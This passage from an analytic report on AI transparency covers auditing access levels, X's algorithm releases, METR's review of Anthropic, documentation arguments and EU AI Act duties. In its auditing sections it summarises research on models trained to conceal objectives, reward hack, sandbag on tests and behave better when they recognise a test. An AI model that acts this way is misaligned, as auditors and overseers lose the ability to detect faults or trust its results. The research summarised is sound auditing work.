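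Outside-the-box access mainly helps auditors decide where to look. If auditors learn that the people who rated a model's answers during training were unrepresentative, they know which biases to test for. Researchers who searched widely used training datasets found child abuse material that others had overlooked and that would have been hard to discover by querying the models.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. The results of a black-box audit come from the system itself, so they match how it behaves in practice, whereas a document may describe something slightly different. The same methods also work on any kind of model. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position, because black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient. The disagreement is about when an auditor needs more access,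 which depends on how much more auditors find with it.

### Audits of models with planted faults

Researchers can measure what investigators discover by planting a fault in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Samuel Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which the model's hidden aim was reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training without doing what the scores are supposed to measure. The researchers trained the model to conceal this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found it.

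Skilled people can sometimes uncover an aim that a model has learned to hide. But a test with four teams and one model is too small to show how much of the success came from training data and how much from interpretability, and the same people cannot repeat the test once they know the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, so that they could repeat the audit many times with different tools:

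1. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers.
2. They trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, using either conversations that demonstrated it or 40,000 invented documents that described it.
3. They trained the models not to confess, again in two ways, one of which was more effective. This made 56 models.
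4. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any of them was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used another model to write many varied openings, which the target model continued as plain text instead of answering as chat messages. This is still black-box access, although it isn't available from a company that offers only a chat window. White-box tools helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models with the stronger training.

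The plain-text tool's success depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviours. The tool found the behaviour in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents, presumably because continuing a text resembles their training. It helped much less with models trained on conversations. An auditor with the 40,000 documents could have read about the behaviour directly, but none of the agent's tools gave access to the training data.

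The best tool also varied with the behaviour. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent noticed this in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which pointed it towards features about regulation. It succeeded in 14 runs with another white-box tool, which describes internal activity in sentences, and in 15 with each of two black-box tools. No white-box tool helped with the model that was kind only to Anthropic's researchers. The agent discovered this behaviour by making the model write the user's messages too, since many of the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic.

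An auditor who has the weights can also use every black-box tool, so these results do not refute Casper and colleagues. Some white-box tools did badly because they misled the agent. When the researchers steered models towards honesty, the models often reported faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads, so its success rate fell to 22.3%. With a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding. A more capable agent might have understood the clue.

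Human investigators can make similar mistakes. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues gave a team five models, some of which deliberately did badly on tests (sandbagging). The team could read transcripts, write its own prompts, and use probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It classified only one model correctly, missing a sandbagger and wrongly accusing all three honest models. The team then got permission to train the models further, which exposed the sandbagger it had missed, but it classified only two of the five correctly. The people who prepared the models had given the honest ones strange habits to confuse the investigators. A developer would have no reason to do this unless it wanted to fool an auditor.

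Training was the most effective method in this game, but investigators can't use it if they are only allowed to ask the model questions. A developer can allow training without handing over the weights, as OpenAI did when it let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's computers.

Black-box audits may also become harder as models write down less of their reasoning. *How to train your model organism* (2026) measured how often models with planted biases mentioned the bias in their chain of thought when they acted on it. The more often a model mentioned its bias, the better an agent with only black-box tools was at finding it, with a correlation of 0.79 (1 would be perfect). Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports suggest that the newest models can solve more problems without writing out the steps, which would leave auditors with less reasoning to examine.

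### X's recommendation code

On March 31, 2023, Twitter released much of the code that chose which posts to show people, but not the learned part of the system. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan analysed the release for the Knight First Amendment Institute in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (2023).

Twitter's system predicted how likely each user was to like, share or reply to a post, multiplied each probability by a fixed weight, and added the results. (Employees chose these weights, unlike the weights of a neural network.) The weights were not in the code, so Twitter published them separately. The weight was 75 for a reply that the post's author then responded to and about −369 for a user reporting the post, according to *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*, a newsletter post from 2026.

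If the system predicts a 10% chance of such a reply and a 1% chance of a report, these two parts of the score come to 0.10 × 75 − 0.01 × 369 = 3.81. If the chance of a report is 3%, they come to −3.57. An outsider who has the formula therefore also needs the probabilities to know how a post will do. Those probabilities came from learned models, and Twitter did not release the models or the data. Narayanan accepts that releasing either would have violated users' privacy. Twitter also withheld the training code for most of the classifiers that detect forbidden content, because it feared people would use the code to evade the rules.

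Outsiders still learned a few things. The formula gave no points for how long a user would pause over a post, which Narayanan welcomed because rewarding this tends to promote trash. It heavily penalised posts that a user would probably mark as uninteresting, so people could improve their feeds by marking posts this way more often. The code also multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. A post's reach also depends on how users react and how the system responds to those reactions, so these posts did not necessarily reach two to four times as many people. Only Twitter could measure the effect on reach, by experiment.

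A researcher at CSMaP, a New York University centre that studies social media and politics, also used the code to disprove claims that Twitter was suppressing posts about Ukraine. The same researcher complained that Twitter had raised the price of research access to its data, which outsiders needed to study the results of running the code, to $500,000 a year. Narayanan considers data much more important than code here, because two models trained on the same data with different algorithms generally behave more alike than two trained on different data with the same algorithm.

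On January 20, 2026, the company, now called X, released code for a newer system, as PPC Land (2026) reported. Elon Musk, its owner, promised to repeat this every four weeks. The new release revealed less about some parts of the system than the 2023 release had. According to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), X withheld the points for each kind of interaction "for security reasons", and included neither the training data nor the trained model. Ruggero Lazzaroni, who simulates social networks at the University of Graz, could not reproduce the system without the model. Outsiders did learn that X filters out posts more than a day old. Some users also posted advice on how to go viral, based on the code, but the computer scientist John Thickstun said they could not draw such conclusions from it.

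Lazzaroni also told Engadget that the old system scored posts by their actual numbers of likes and shares, while the new one uses a language model's predictions. The change may have been smaller than that, since the old system already relied on learned predictions, according to Narayanan. But it also had hundreds of hand-engineered features, while the version X released on May 15, 2026 is mostly a single transformer. As the learned part of a system grows, investigators can learn less from the code about what the system does.

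Google made a similar argument in 2021, when it lobbied the European Union on its AI law. It claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. X's releases give it some support, but they don't justify withholding weights or data, which the researchers lacked.

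### Internal records at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal data on training, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models. It also interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

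In a public risk report that August, Anthropic had stated that AI made its research much faster but had not yet doubled its speed. METR also read a private version, which Brinsa describes as less certain. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and considered a higher figure plausible. From the private version's numbers, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was true by that measure, but "roughly two" would have been more informative.

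The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at about a doubling of the pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers of the public report alone could not have made this comparison.

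METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with only the public models, someone could argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting acceleration. The scores of newer, unreleased models were important evidence because they made that explanation less likely.

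The figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and Lorica notes that it falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. METR also attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but this estimate was subjective, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about AI's share.

Readers of the public assessment cannot resolve these doubts, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, and had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder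 to check.

Others could still draw conclusions from the public version. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. But anyone who doubts METR's judgment has to take it on trust or ignore it, at least where it rests on the hidden evidence.

A careful reader can sometimes find weaknesses in a developer's argument from the document alone. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey of how staff used the models had too small a sample and badly framed questions. Investigators usually need the underlying data to discover that a conclusion is wrong, rather than just poorly supported.

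### Security and cost

Developers worry that auditors with deeper access will leak models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues propose that auditors run their tests on the developer's computers without being able to copy the weights, or work in a secure room at the company. The first option is hard to make safe because internal activity can reveal the weights. For example, one neuron in the loan model multiplies income, debts and late payments by 0.5, −0.4 and −0.6. An auditor could set one input to 1 and the others to 0, then read the total before the neuron turns negative numbers into zero. That total is the input's weight, so three queries reveal all three weights exactly. Reconstructing a large model would take far more work, but a developer would still have to restrict what auditors can read or how often.

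A secure room protects weights better than ideas, which an auditor can remember without copying any files. In the METR assessment, Anthropic was concerned about revealing ideas that could help competitors speed up their research. Confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules, which financial auditors already have, are more useful for protecting ideas. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly hire each other's researchers. Secrecy is therefore a much stronger reason not to publish evidence than not to show it to an appointed auditor, and Anthropic's decision to show its evidence to METR supports this.

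Deeper audits also take more time. The investigators in Taylor and colleagues' main game had 240 person-hours for five models, and METR spent 11 weeks on one question at one company. A developer with many small models could not do this for each of them. Casper and colleagues call for more access where a system needs more scrutiny, but they don't demand the same audit for every system. They also want auditors to state what access they had, which takes almost no effort and would let readers judge an audit that found no problems.

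The cases above compare as follows:

| Access | Case | What investigators found | What remained hidden or uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | AuditBench | The planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs | Most behaviours that seldom show in ordinary answers |
| Plain-text prompting, with a second model's help | AuditBench | The behaviour in 58.0% of runs | Many behaviours learned from conversations |
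| Chat and internal activity | AuditBench | Slightly more than with chat on some models, less on others | Whether a better agent would have understood the clues |
| Prompts, transcripts and probes | Sandbagging game | The right verdict on 1 of 5 models | One sandbagger, and the innocence of three models |
| Permission to train the models as well | Sandbagging game | The right verdict on 2 of 5 models | How to tell hidden ability from new learning |
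| Code without the trained model or data | X, 2023 and January 2026 | Some rules, such as the boost for subscribers in 2023 | Why a particular post spreads |
| Internal records and interviews | METR at Anthropic | Progress about twice as fast, and an August report that understated it | The exact rate, and how much of it was due to AI |
| The redacted assessment | Readers of METR's work | METR's conclusions and its benchmark analysis | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

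Only the rows on AuditBench and the sandbagging game compare different kinds of access to the same models. In the sandbagging game, the team also had another 80 person-hours when it was allowed to train the models, so the extra time may have helped. Neither experiment tested how much the training data or a full technical report would have added. X and Anthropic each gave outsiders one mix of information, and nobody knows what the same people would have found with a different mix.

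## Does publishing design documentation supply the transparency that matters?

Design documentation answers some questions about an AI system well and others hardly at all, and people who disagree about its value often have different questions in mind. A novelist may want to know whether a company trained a model on her books, while a safety researcher wants to know whether the model would deceive its users. Some people think accountability depends on documentation. Others think documentation misses the main danger, that test results matter more than documents or explanations, or that disclosure achieves little unless somebody can act on it.

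### Documentation as a record of human choices

The case for documentation begins with the people who build AI systems and decide to release them. Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, argues that calling a system impossible to understand is a category error, because it shifts attention from the people who built the system to the machinery. Whoever deploys a system has judged it good enough for some purpose, and outsiders can ask for the reasons even if nobody can follow the system's calculations. Kroll therefore wants companies to write down and disclose their assumptions, choices and grounds for thinking the system adequate. If a company applies machine learning to data without asking what the result should capture, Kroll would call any harm malpractice.

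One of Kroll's examples is a credit model that learns to judge borrowers by the quality of their clothes. Well-dressed people may repay more often, but nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, and a borrower could manipulate the score by buying a suit. Anyone who read a list of the model's inputs could object to the use of clothing without knowing how much weight the model gave it.

Kroll also doubts that a right to an explanation would do much to protect people. Suppose the bank refuses 30% of applicants from one part of a city and 10% from another, and sends each refused applicant a letter truthfully saying that their debts are too high. No applicant could discover the difference in refusal rates from their own letter.

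Later work makes the same argument under the name of traceability. *Outlining Traceability* (2021) argues that people need to establish how a system was created and for what purpose, as well as how it worked. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes traceability as the ability to link an outcome to design choices, uses of data and the people responsible. In the nurse's case, a record that made this possible would identify the version of the model that scored her, the past loans used to build it and the employee who approved its use. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* makes a broader case, calling transparency about AI companies' practices an "essential public good" because these companies have so much influence over the economy and society.

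Some human choices are worth documenting because even the people who build a system doubt them. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky (2023), in *AI Transparency in Practice*, surveyed 52 people who worked on transparency at organisations that build AI, and interviewed seven more. The samples for individual questions were tiny, but 92% of 24 respondents said they knew what their system was trained to maximise, and only 68% of 25 thought this measure matched the system's stated goal. For example, a company might advertise a pricing system as a way to find the market price when the system maximises property owners' profits. A mismatch like this is easy to describe in a document but could be hard to infer from the model's weights.

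A good record still doesn't settle whether a choice was right. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), a paper on software engineering, notes that official standards define traceability in ways that already begin to include justification, but that the traced record can't establish whether the justification is sound. The bank's file may show that on March 3 a manager approved the use of late payments, with the test results attached, but someone still has to judge whether those results were good enough.

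Kroll's argument also fits a loan model better than a chatbot. A bank can say why it believes a model predicts defaults, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't do the same for every use people will find for it. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky point out that it is harder even to know what questions to ask about such systems. Kroll could reply that developers should permit only the uses they have checked. That would be consistent, but it would rule out much of what people now do with chatbots.

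### The risk in what a model has learned

*The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, makes the best-known argument for looking inside the model instead. It compares training a model to growing a plant. A gardener chooses the species, the water and the trellis, but not the plant's exact shape. Developers likewise set the training conditions, and the model's mechanisms emerge from them.

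A developer could document every choice it made and still leave out what Amodei fears most, which is that training might give a model a tendency to deceive people or seek power. Nobody would have chosen that tendency, so it wouldn't appear in the records. Asking the model is also unreliable, and Amodei compares it to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. His long-term hope is a kind of brain scan for models that would reveal these tendencies and other weaknesses, such as the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

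Amodei's essay acknowledges that, when he wrote it, there was no solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in truly real-world conditions. The incidents that led Anthropic's interpretability team to change its priorities in 2026 make the worry harder to dismiss. It is less clear that the remedy, interpretability, has advanced. Anthropic wanted it to detect most problems in models reliably by 2027, but auditors' mixed results with tools for reading internal activity suggest that this is still some way off.

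Amodei still proposes that companies disclose their safety and security practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. This is conduct reporting (Level 1). He argues against requiring companies to scan their models for now, because it is unclear what such a law should require. The disclosure proposal also suits Anthropic, which discloses little about its data and computing and, as Amodei says openly, hopes to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability. Anthropic's interest is a reason not to treat the proposed law as a substitute for design documentation, though it is no reason to reject the argument about hidden tendencies.

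Defenders of documentation can reply that somebody chose to release the model, even if nobody chose its deceptive tendency. Knowing who made that decision is enough to assign responsibility, and may be all a court needs to award compensation, but it doesn't help anyone find the tendency before release. The disagreement is therefore largely about which harms to expect. Records of who decided what are very useful when people can notice and correct a harm, as with a biased loan model, but much less useful when the harm is irreversible or nobody would notice it in time.

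### Judging systems by their results

People often rely on things they cannot explain. In a 2019 article on medical decisions, the philosopher Alex John London pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. London argued that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, verified good results can matter more than an explanation of them. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, recalls a similar point by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, that physicists used some simulations based on random numbers even though these were too complicated in practice for anyone to follow. Kroll agrees that careful validation and experiments do more than detailed explanations to make software understandable.

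A related complaint is that critics hold machines to a higher standard than people. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that human decisions have serious transparency problems of their own, and that some proposals for explainable AI set the bar higher than is necessary or helpful. A loan officer who turns down the nurse can give a reason, but may have made it up afterwards. This is a fair objection to demanding a complete account of every calculation, but there are good reasons to ask somewhat more of a model than of a person. A bank may use the same model at every branch, so a bias in it could affect many more customers than one officer's prejudice would. People also have much more experience of how other people go wrong than of how neural networks do.

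Companies can let outsiders check their conduct without publishing how a system works. In the 2017 article *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll and several co-authors argued that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. They proposed using cryptography. For the loan model, it could work like this:

1. Before it scores anyone, the bank publishes a commitment, a short string of characters calculated from the model. The string doesn't reveal the model, but the bank cannot later pretend that it came from a different one.
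2. The bank scores each applicant.
3. Along with each decision, it supplies a zero-knowledge proof. This is a mathematical proof that the committed model gives this score for this applicant's data, and it reveals nothing else about the model.

The nurse could then be sure that the bank had used the same model for her as for everyone else, but not that the model was any good, because a bank can apply a bad rule consistently.

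Testing has limits as well. If a developer tries a model in 10,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds no serious failure, the "rule of three" gives an upper limit of about 3 in 10,000 for the true failure rate, with 95% confidence. At that rate, a model that handles a million conversations a day would fail about 300 times a day. The limit also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same in both, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved better when it recognised a test.

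What a test measures also matters. The pneumonia model that gave asthma patients a low risk of death was accurate but dangerous to use. A trial that compared patients treated with and without the model's advice could have revealed the danger, though it might have harmed some patients. Kroll describes a similar problem in lending. If a bank finds that its model underrates a minority group and raises every member's score, it may lend to members who can't repay and leave the group worse off. Someone would have to track the loans to discover this.

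People who want to judge AI by its results also need developers to publish those results. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, developers of the most advanced models rarely report scores on benchmarks for responsible AI, such as tests of fairness and safety. Even good scores may not satisfy the public. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky cite researchers who think most citizens would distrust a system if they were told only that it was safe but nobody could explain it.

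### Disclosure without the power to act

All these arguments assume that somebody will use the information. Ananny and Crawford (2018) challenge this assumption in *Seeing without knowing*, which describes ten limitations of transparency as an ideal. Exposure changes little if an organisation, such as a data broker, has no reason to fear shame. An organisation can also release so much material that nobody finds the important part. Even honest disclosure burdens individuals with finding the information, interpreting it and deciding what to do about it. And if a company publishes all its code and data, they go out of date as the system changes. Ananny and Crawford would rather examine the whole arrangement of people, institutions and software than look inside one part of it.

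*Transparent to whom?* similarly concludes that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* lists other requirements for accountability: identifiable people, some way to question them and the possibility of consequences. If the bank gave the nurse a complete technical file but nobody there could reverse the decision, she would be better informed but would still not get the loan.

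In other cases, people have the power to act but lack the information. Authors can already sue over the use of their books, but they first need some reason to think that a company used their work. Ananny and Crawford are right that disclosure is not enough by itself, but that doesn't make it less important than power, since either can be missing. Disclosure and power also affect each other. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky found that leaders of organisations rarely prioritised transparency, partly because they felt little pressure to comply with legislation.

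### Five questions people ask about AI

The value of each kind of transparency is easier to judge with particular questions.

An author who wants to know whether her work was in the training data can search the data if the developer publishes it. A precise list of sources may be almost as good, but she can't learn anything from a description like "publicly available web pages". A developer that can't publish the data could let people search it without downloading it. The model's weights are of little help. A model that recites long passages of a novel was probably trained on them, but models don't recite most of the works they were trained on. Even a search that finds nothing isn't conclusive, because outsiders can't confirm that the published data is all the developer used.

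**Why was I refused a loan?** A full answer requires an explanation of the learned computation. For a model with 21 weights, the weights nearly provide one, because a patient person could work through the sum. The nurse may care more about what she could change to get the loan, which the bank can find out by rerunning the model with different figures. If she wants to know why the bank thinks it fair to count late payments at all, she needs the design documentation.

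Tests and today's tools for examining a model's internals can reveal that it pursues a hidden aim, but they cannot rule this out. Design documentation can help investigators decide what to look for. For instance, if they know what a developer rewarded in training, they can check whether the model learned to earn the reward by cheating.

**How much energy did training use?** The developer has to disclose this or give enough detail for an estimate, because nobody can work it out from the weights or from an explanation of the model's computation. For example, 10,000 chips each drawing 700 watts for 60 days would use about 10 million kilowatt-hours, not counting cooling. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, ten of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index disclosed none of the key information on environmental impact, including energy use. Companies have less excuse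 for not answering this than any of the other four questions, because a total for energy reveals very little about their methods.

An auditor with access to a developer's logs can find out whether it ran a safety test before releasing a model. Anyone with the weights and the test can run it today, but that won't show whether the developer ran it before the release. The developer could also publish a cryptographic commitment to its logs before each release, so that it couldn't rewrite them undetected after an accident.

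| Question | Level that answers it best | What else helps | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was my work in the training data? | Level 3, the data itself | A precise list of sources (Level 2) | The published data may be incomplete |
| Why was I refused a loan? | Level 4 | What would have changed the result (Level 1), and the reasons for using each input (Level 2) | A correct explanation may describe an unfair rule |
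| Does the model pursue a hidden aim? | Level 4, once the methods are good enough | Tests (Level 1), an account of what training rewarded (Level 2), access to the weights (Level 3) | A clean result does not rule out a hidden aim |
| How much energy did training use? | Level 2 | Meter readings for an auditor | Companies may leave out failed runs or cooling |
| Was the safety test run? | Level 1, with logs for an auditor | The test's code and the weights, to repeat the test (Level 3) | The test may have been a poor one |

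Design documentation is the best source for only one of the five answers, but it helps with three others. So it supplies part of the transparency that matters, and explanations of models will not replace it, however good they become.

### What users, builders and policymakers want

People who use AI seem to want something different from what developers document. Smith and colleagues asked the people in their survey to rate 13 transparency features, from labels on AI-generated text to independent audits, and to state whether the AI tool they used offered each one. All three groups rated the features as about equally important, on a scale rescaled to run from 0 to 100. They differed much more in what they thought they were getting:

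| | Users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average importance of the 13 features | 82 | 84 | 83 |
| Average share who said a feature was available | 47% | 65% | 60% |
| Know of or have used system cards | 29% | 73% | 68% |
| Know of model cards | 32% | 76% | 70% |

The second row leaves out people who answered "I don't know". Of the 400 people surveyed, 121 gave that answer when asked whether independent audits were available. The figures therefore measure what people had noticed rather than what companies had published.

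Smith and colleagues also asked people to choose the three features they would find most useful in a particular situation. When users imagined asking a chatbot about a headache, 74% chose sources and 66% an explanation, while 22% chose information on the training data, 6% public documentation and 4% an independent audit. Limits on what the system should be used for were chosen by 44%, compared with 12% for a low-stakes question about the magnetic north pole. Among builders who imagined choosing a model for a product, the share who picked at least one feature about how companies build and govern their models rose from 56% to 77%.

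These results don't show that users want Level 4. In the headache example, the "explanation" was the chatbot's statement that it had reviewed medical articles and health websites. A model can produce such a statement whether or not it describes what the model computed. The same is true of the chatbot's statement that it was "96% confident", though all three groups rated the importance of confidence scores much higher than their availability. Users could easily get both features without being better informed.

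Documentation can be useful even if few users read it. Most people never read the safety file for a lift, but they benefit if an inspector does. Smith and colleagues warn against using their findings to justify less disclosure, and recommend presenting the same information in forms that more people can use. Listing better sources under a chatbot's answers would not address the concern of one user in a focus group, who asked about AI companies, "Who is going to hold them responsible?"

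### Information that moves out of public view

Inspectors can work from private files, and companies now share more information privately. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies, researchers and civil society groups, warns in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on private disclosure. The report reviews more than 150 documents to assess how 13 developers publicly document the effects of their models after release.

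The report found that the leading companies had made significant progress in publishing how people use their models, and moderate progress in reporting incidents and violations of their policies. Other companies had made only limited progress in reporting incidents. The public now has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. For example, companies report child sexual abuse material that people upload or generate, but the extent of other misuse is unknown. Companies also measure environmental effects in different ways, which makes their figures hard to compare.

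The report assesses public documents, so it is better evidence of what the public lacks than of how much companies share privately. Private disclosure can also be useful. METR learned more from Anthropic's confidential records than Anthropic was willing to publish, and a regulator may be the best audience for the details of a dangerous security flaw. But a confidential file doesn't help an author decide whether to sue or a town find out how much electricity a new model needs. The public also has to rely on the regulator's diligence. Partnership on AI argues that private disclosure alone cannot create trust, which seems right at least for people who don't already trust the regulator.

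### The costs of openness

Openness can help competitors and people who want to misuse AI, but the risk depends on what a developer reveals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated several kinds of openness in a 2017 paper. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, reaches a different judgment on most of them:

| Kind of openness | Bostrom's judgment | Main reason | Closest level |
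|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific ideas and source code | Good in the short term, potentially harmful near the arrival of very advanced AI | Competitors catch up, so the leader cannot afford to slow down | 2 and 3 |
| Data | No separate judgment | – | 2 and 3 |
| Safety methods | Clearly good, if little else leaks out | Outsiders can improve them | 1 |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed | Society can prepare, but the race may speed up | 1 |
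| Goals, values and governance | Generally good | Rivals and the public have more reason to trust the project | 1 |

The main worry about openness concerns the last stage of a race to build AI that far exceeds human abilities. Suppose the leading developer has a working system but needs six more months to make it safe. If its rivals have the same algorithms and are only weeks behind, waiting may lose it the lead, and a less careful developer may finish first. A safety measure that makes a system slower creates the same problem. Openness also helps here, because a small group is less likely to monopolise advanced AI if many others can build it.

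Bostrom gives a reason to be open about safety in particular. A developer that overestimates its system's abilities soon finds out, because the system fails at its tasks, but one that overestimates the system's safety may not find out until something goes badly wrong. The second developer therefore has more need of outsiders who don't share its optimism.

Bostrom considers the old economic argument that companies invest less in research if others can freely use the results. Some of the incentive would remain, because copying an idea takes time and effort, and companies that let researchers publish find it easier to hire good ones. Bostrom therefore expects a company that voluntarily opens up its basic research to speed up progress a little, but is unsure what would happen if a law or social pressure forced every company to do so.

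Design documentation includes items from different rows of the table. A new training method could help a rival catch up. The energy used, the pay of data workers and the names of licensed sources would help a rival much less, so fear of a race is a poor reason to hide them. Bostrom does not discuss trained weights separately, although they matter most for misuse. There is therefore a stronger case for caution about releasing weights than about describing how a developer made them.

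When Bostrom wrote, leading companies published much of their research. He suggested that a developer might reasonably start out open and become closed later, when secrecy mattered more. But if developers do this, nobody can treat their early openness as a promise to share the benefits of advanced AI. Bostrom's example of a developer that made openness part of its brand was OpenAI, which now publishes much less about the design of its models.

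## What does European Union law require developers to disclose, and to whom?

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies like OpenAI to keep a written record of how they designed their models. The record is mainly for regulators, who have to request it. Business customers get a shorter version, and the public gets a summary of the training data. People affected by an automated decision have separate rights to an explanation under the AI Act and the EU's older data protection law.

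### Four duties for developers of general-purpose models

The documentation rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which companies can build into many products. The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which shows the text after amendments in July 2026, lists four things their developers must do:

- write technical documentation, keep it up to date, and provide it on request to national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules
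- give information to downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own systems
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training

Annex XI (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists the minimum contents of the regulators' file. Together they form a nearly complete design record: the architecture, the number of parameters, the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the origin and filtering of the data, the computing resources and the energy used. Several large companies that earned no points for data properties or computing in the Transparency Index must therefore record these facts, even if they never publish them.

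The annex comes close to Level 4 where it requires developers to describe "the relevance of the different parameters, as applicable". "Parameters" more likely means settings that the developer chose than weights, because the phrase appears in a passage about the design and the training process. If it does mean weights, nobody could describe the relevance of each one in a model with a trillion of them, and the words "as applicable" could let developers omit the description. Nothing else in the annex concerns how the trained model turns inputs into outputs.

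Downstream providers get less information. Under Annex XII, on the European Commission's website, developers must tell them the model's architecture, its number of parameters, the largest input it accepts, and the type, origin and curation of the data. Downstream providers have no right to the training method or the computing and energy figures. The disclosures are meant to help them understand what the model can and can't do and comply with their own duties under the Act. A company building a customer-service chatbot can do without the energy figures, but it would benefit from knowing what the developer rewarded in training, because that suggests which faults to test for.

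### The Model Documentation Form, item by item

The annexes list topics without fixing how much a developer has to write about each. A voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills this gap. In its transparency chapter, Oliver and Bommasani, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, provide a form with recommended lengths and tick boxes for each audience. These are the main items in the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*:

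| Item | Recommended length or precision | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 20 words | yes | yes | yes |
| Design specifications | 100 words | yes | yes | no |
| Number of parameters | two significant figures | yes | range only | range only |
| Intended or prohibited uses | 200 words | yes | yes | yes |
| Kinds of system the model suits | up to 300 words | yes | yes | yes |
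| Means of integration, hardware and software | 100 words each | no | no | yes |
| Training process | 400 words | yes | yes | no |
| Reasons for the main training choices | 200 words | yes | yes | no |
| Type and origin of the data | tick boxes | yes | yes | yes |
| How the developer obtained and selected the data | 300 words | yes | yes | no |
| Amount of data | two significant figures | yes | one significant figure | no |
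| Subjects, regions and languages in the data | 200 words | yes | yes | no |
| Cleaning and processing of the data | 300 words | yes | yes | yes |
| Checks for unsuitable sources | 400 words | yes | yes | no |
| Checks for bias | 200 words | yes | yes | no |
| Training time | days, and days per type of chip | yes | range only | no |
| Calculations used in training | two significant figures | yes | power of ten only | no |
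| Energy used in training | two significant figures | yes | yes | no |

The form's recommended lengths add up to about 3,000 words. Downstream providers get about 1,100 of those words. Most explain how to use the model, and only 320 describe how the developer made it.

Twenty words can describe a model's architecture in useful detail. For example, "A transformer with 32 layers, a width of 4,096, a feed-forward width of 14,336 and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens" is exactly 20 words long and gives an engineer most of what they need to count the parameters of Llama 3.1 8B. But the form's own example is "a transformer architecture", which is true of most leading models, so a developer that wants to reveal nothing can copy it.

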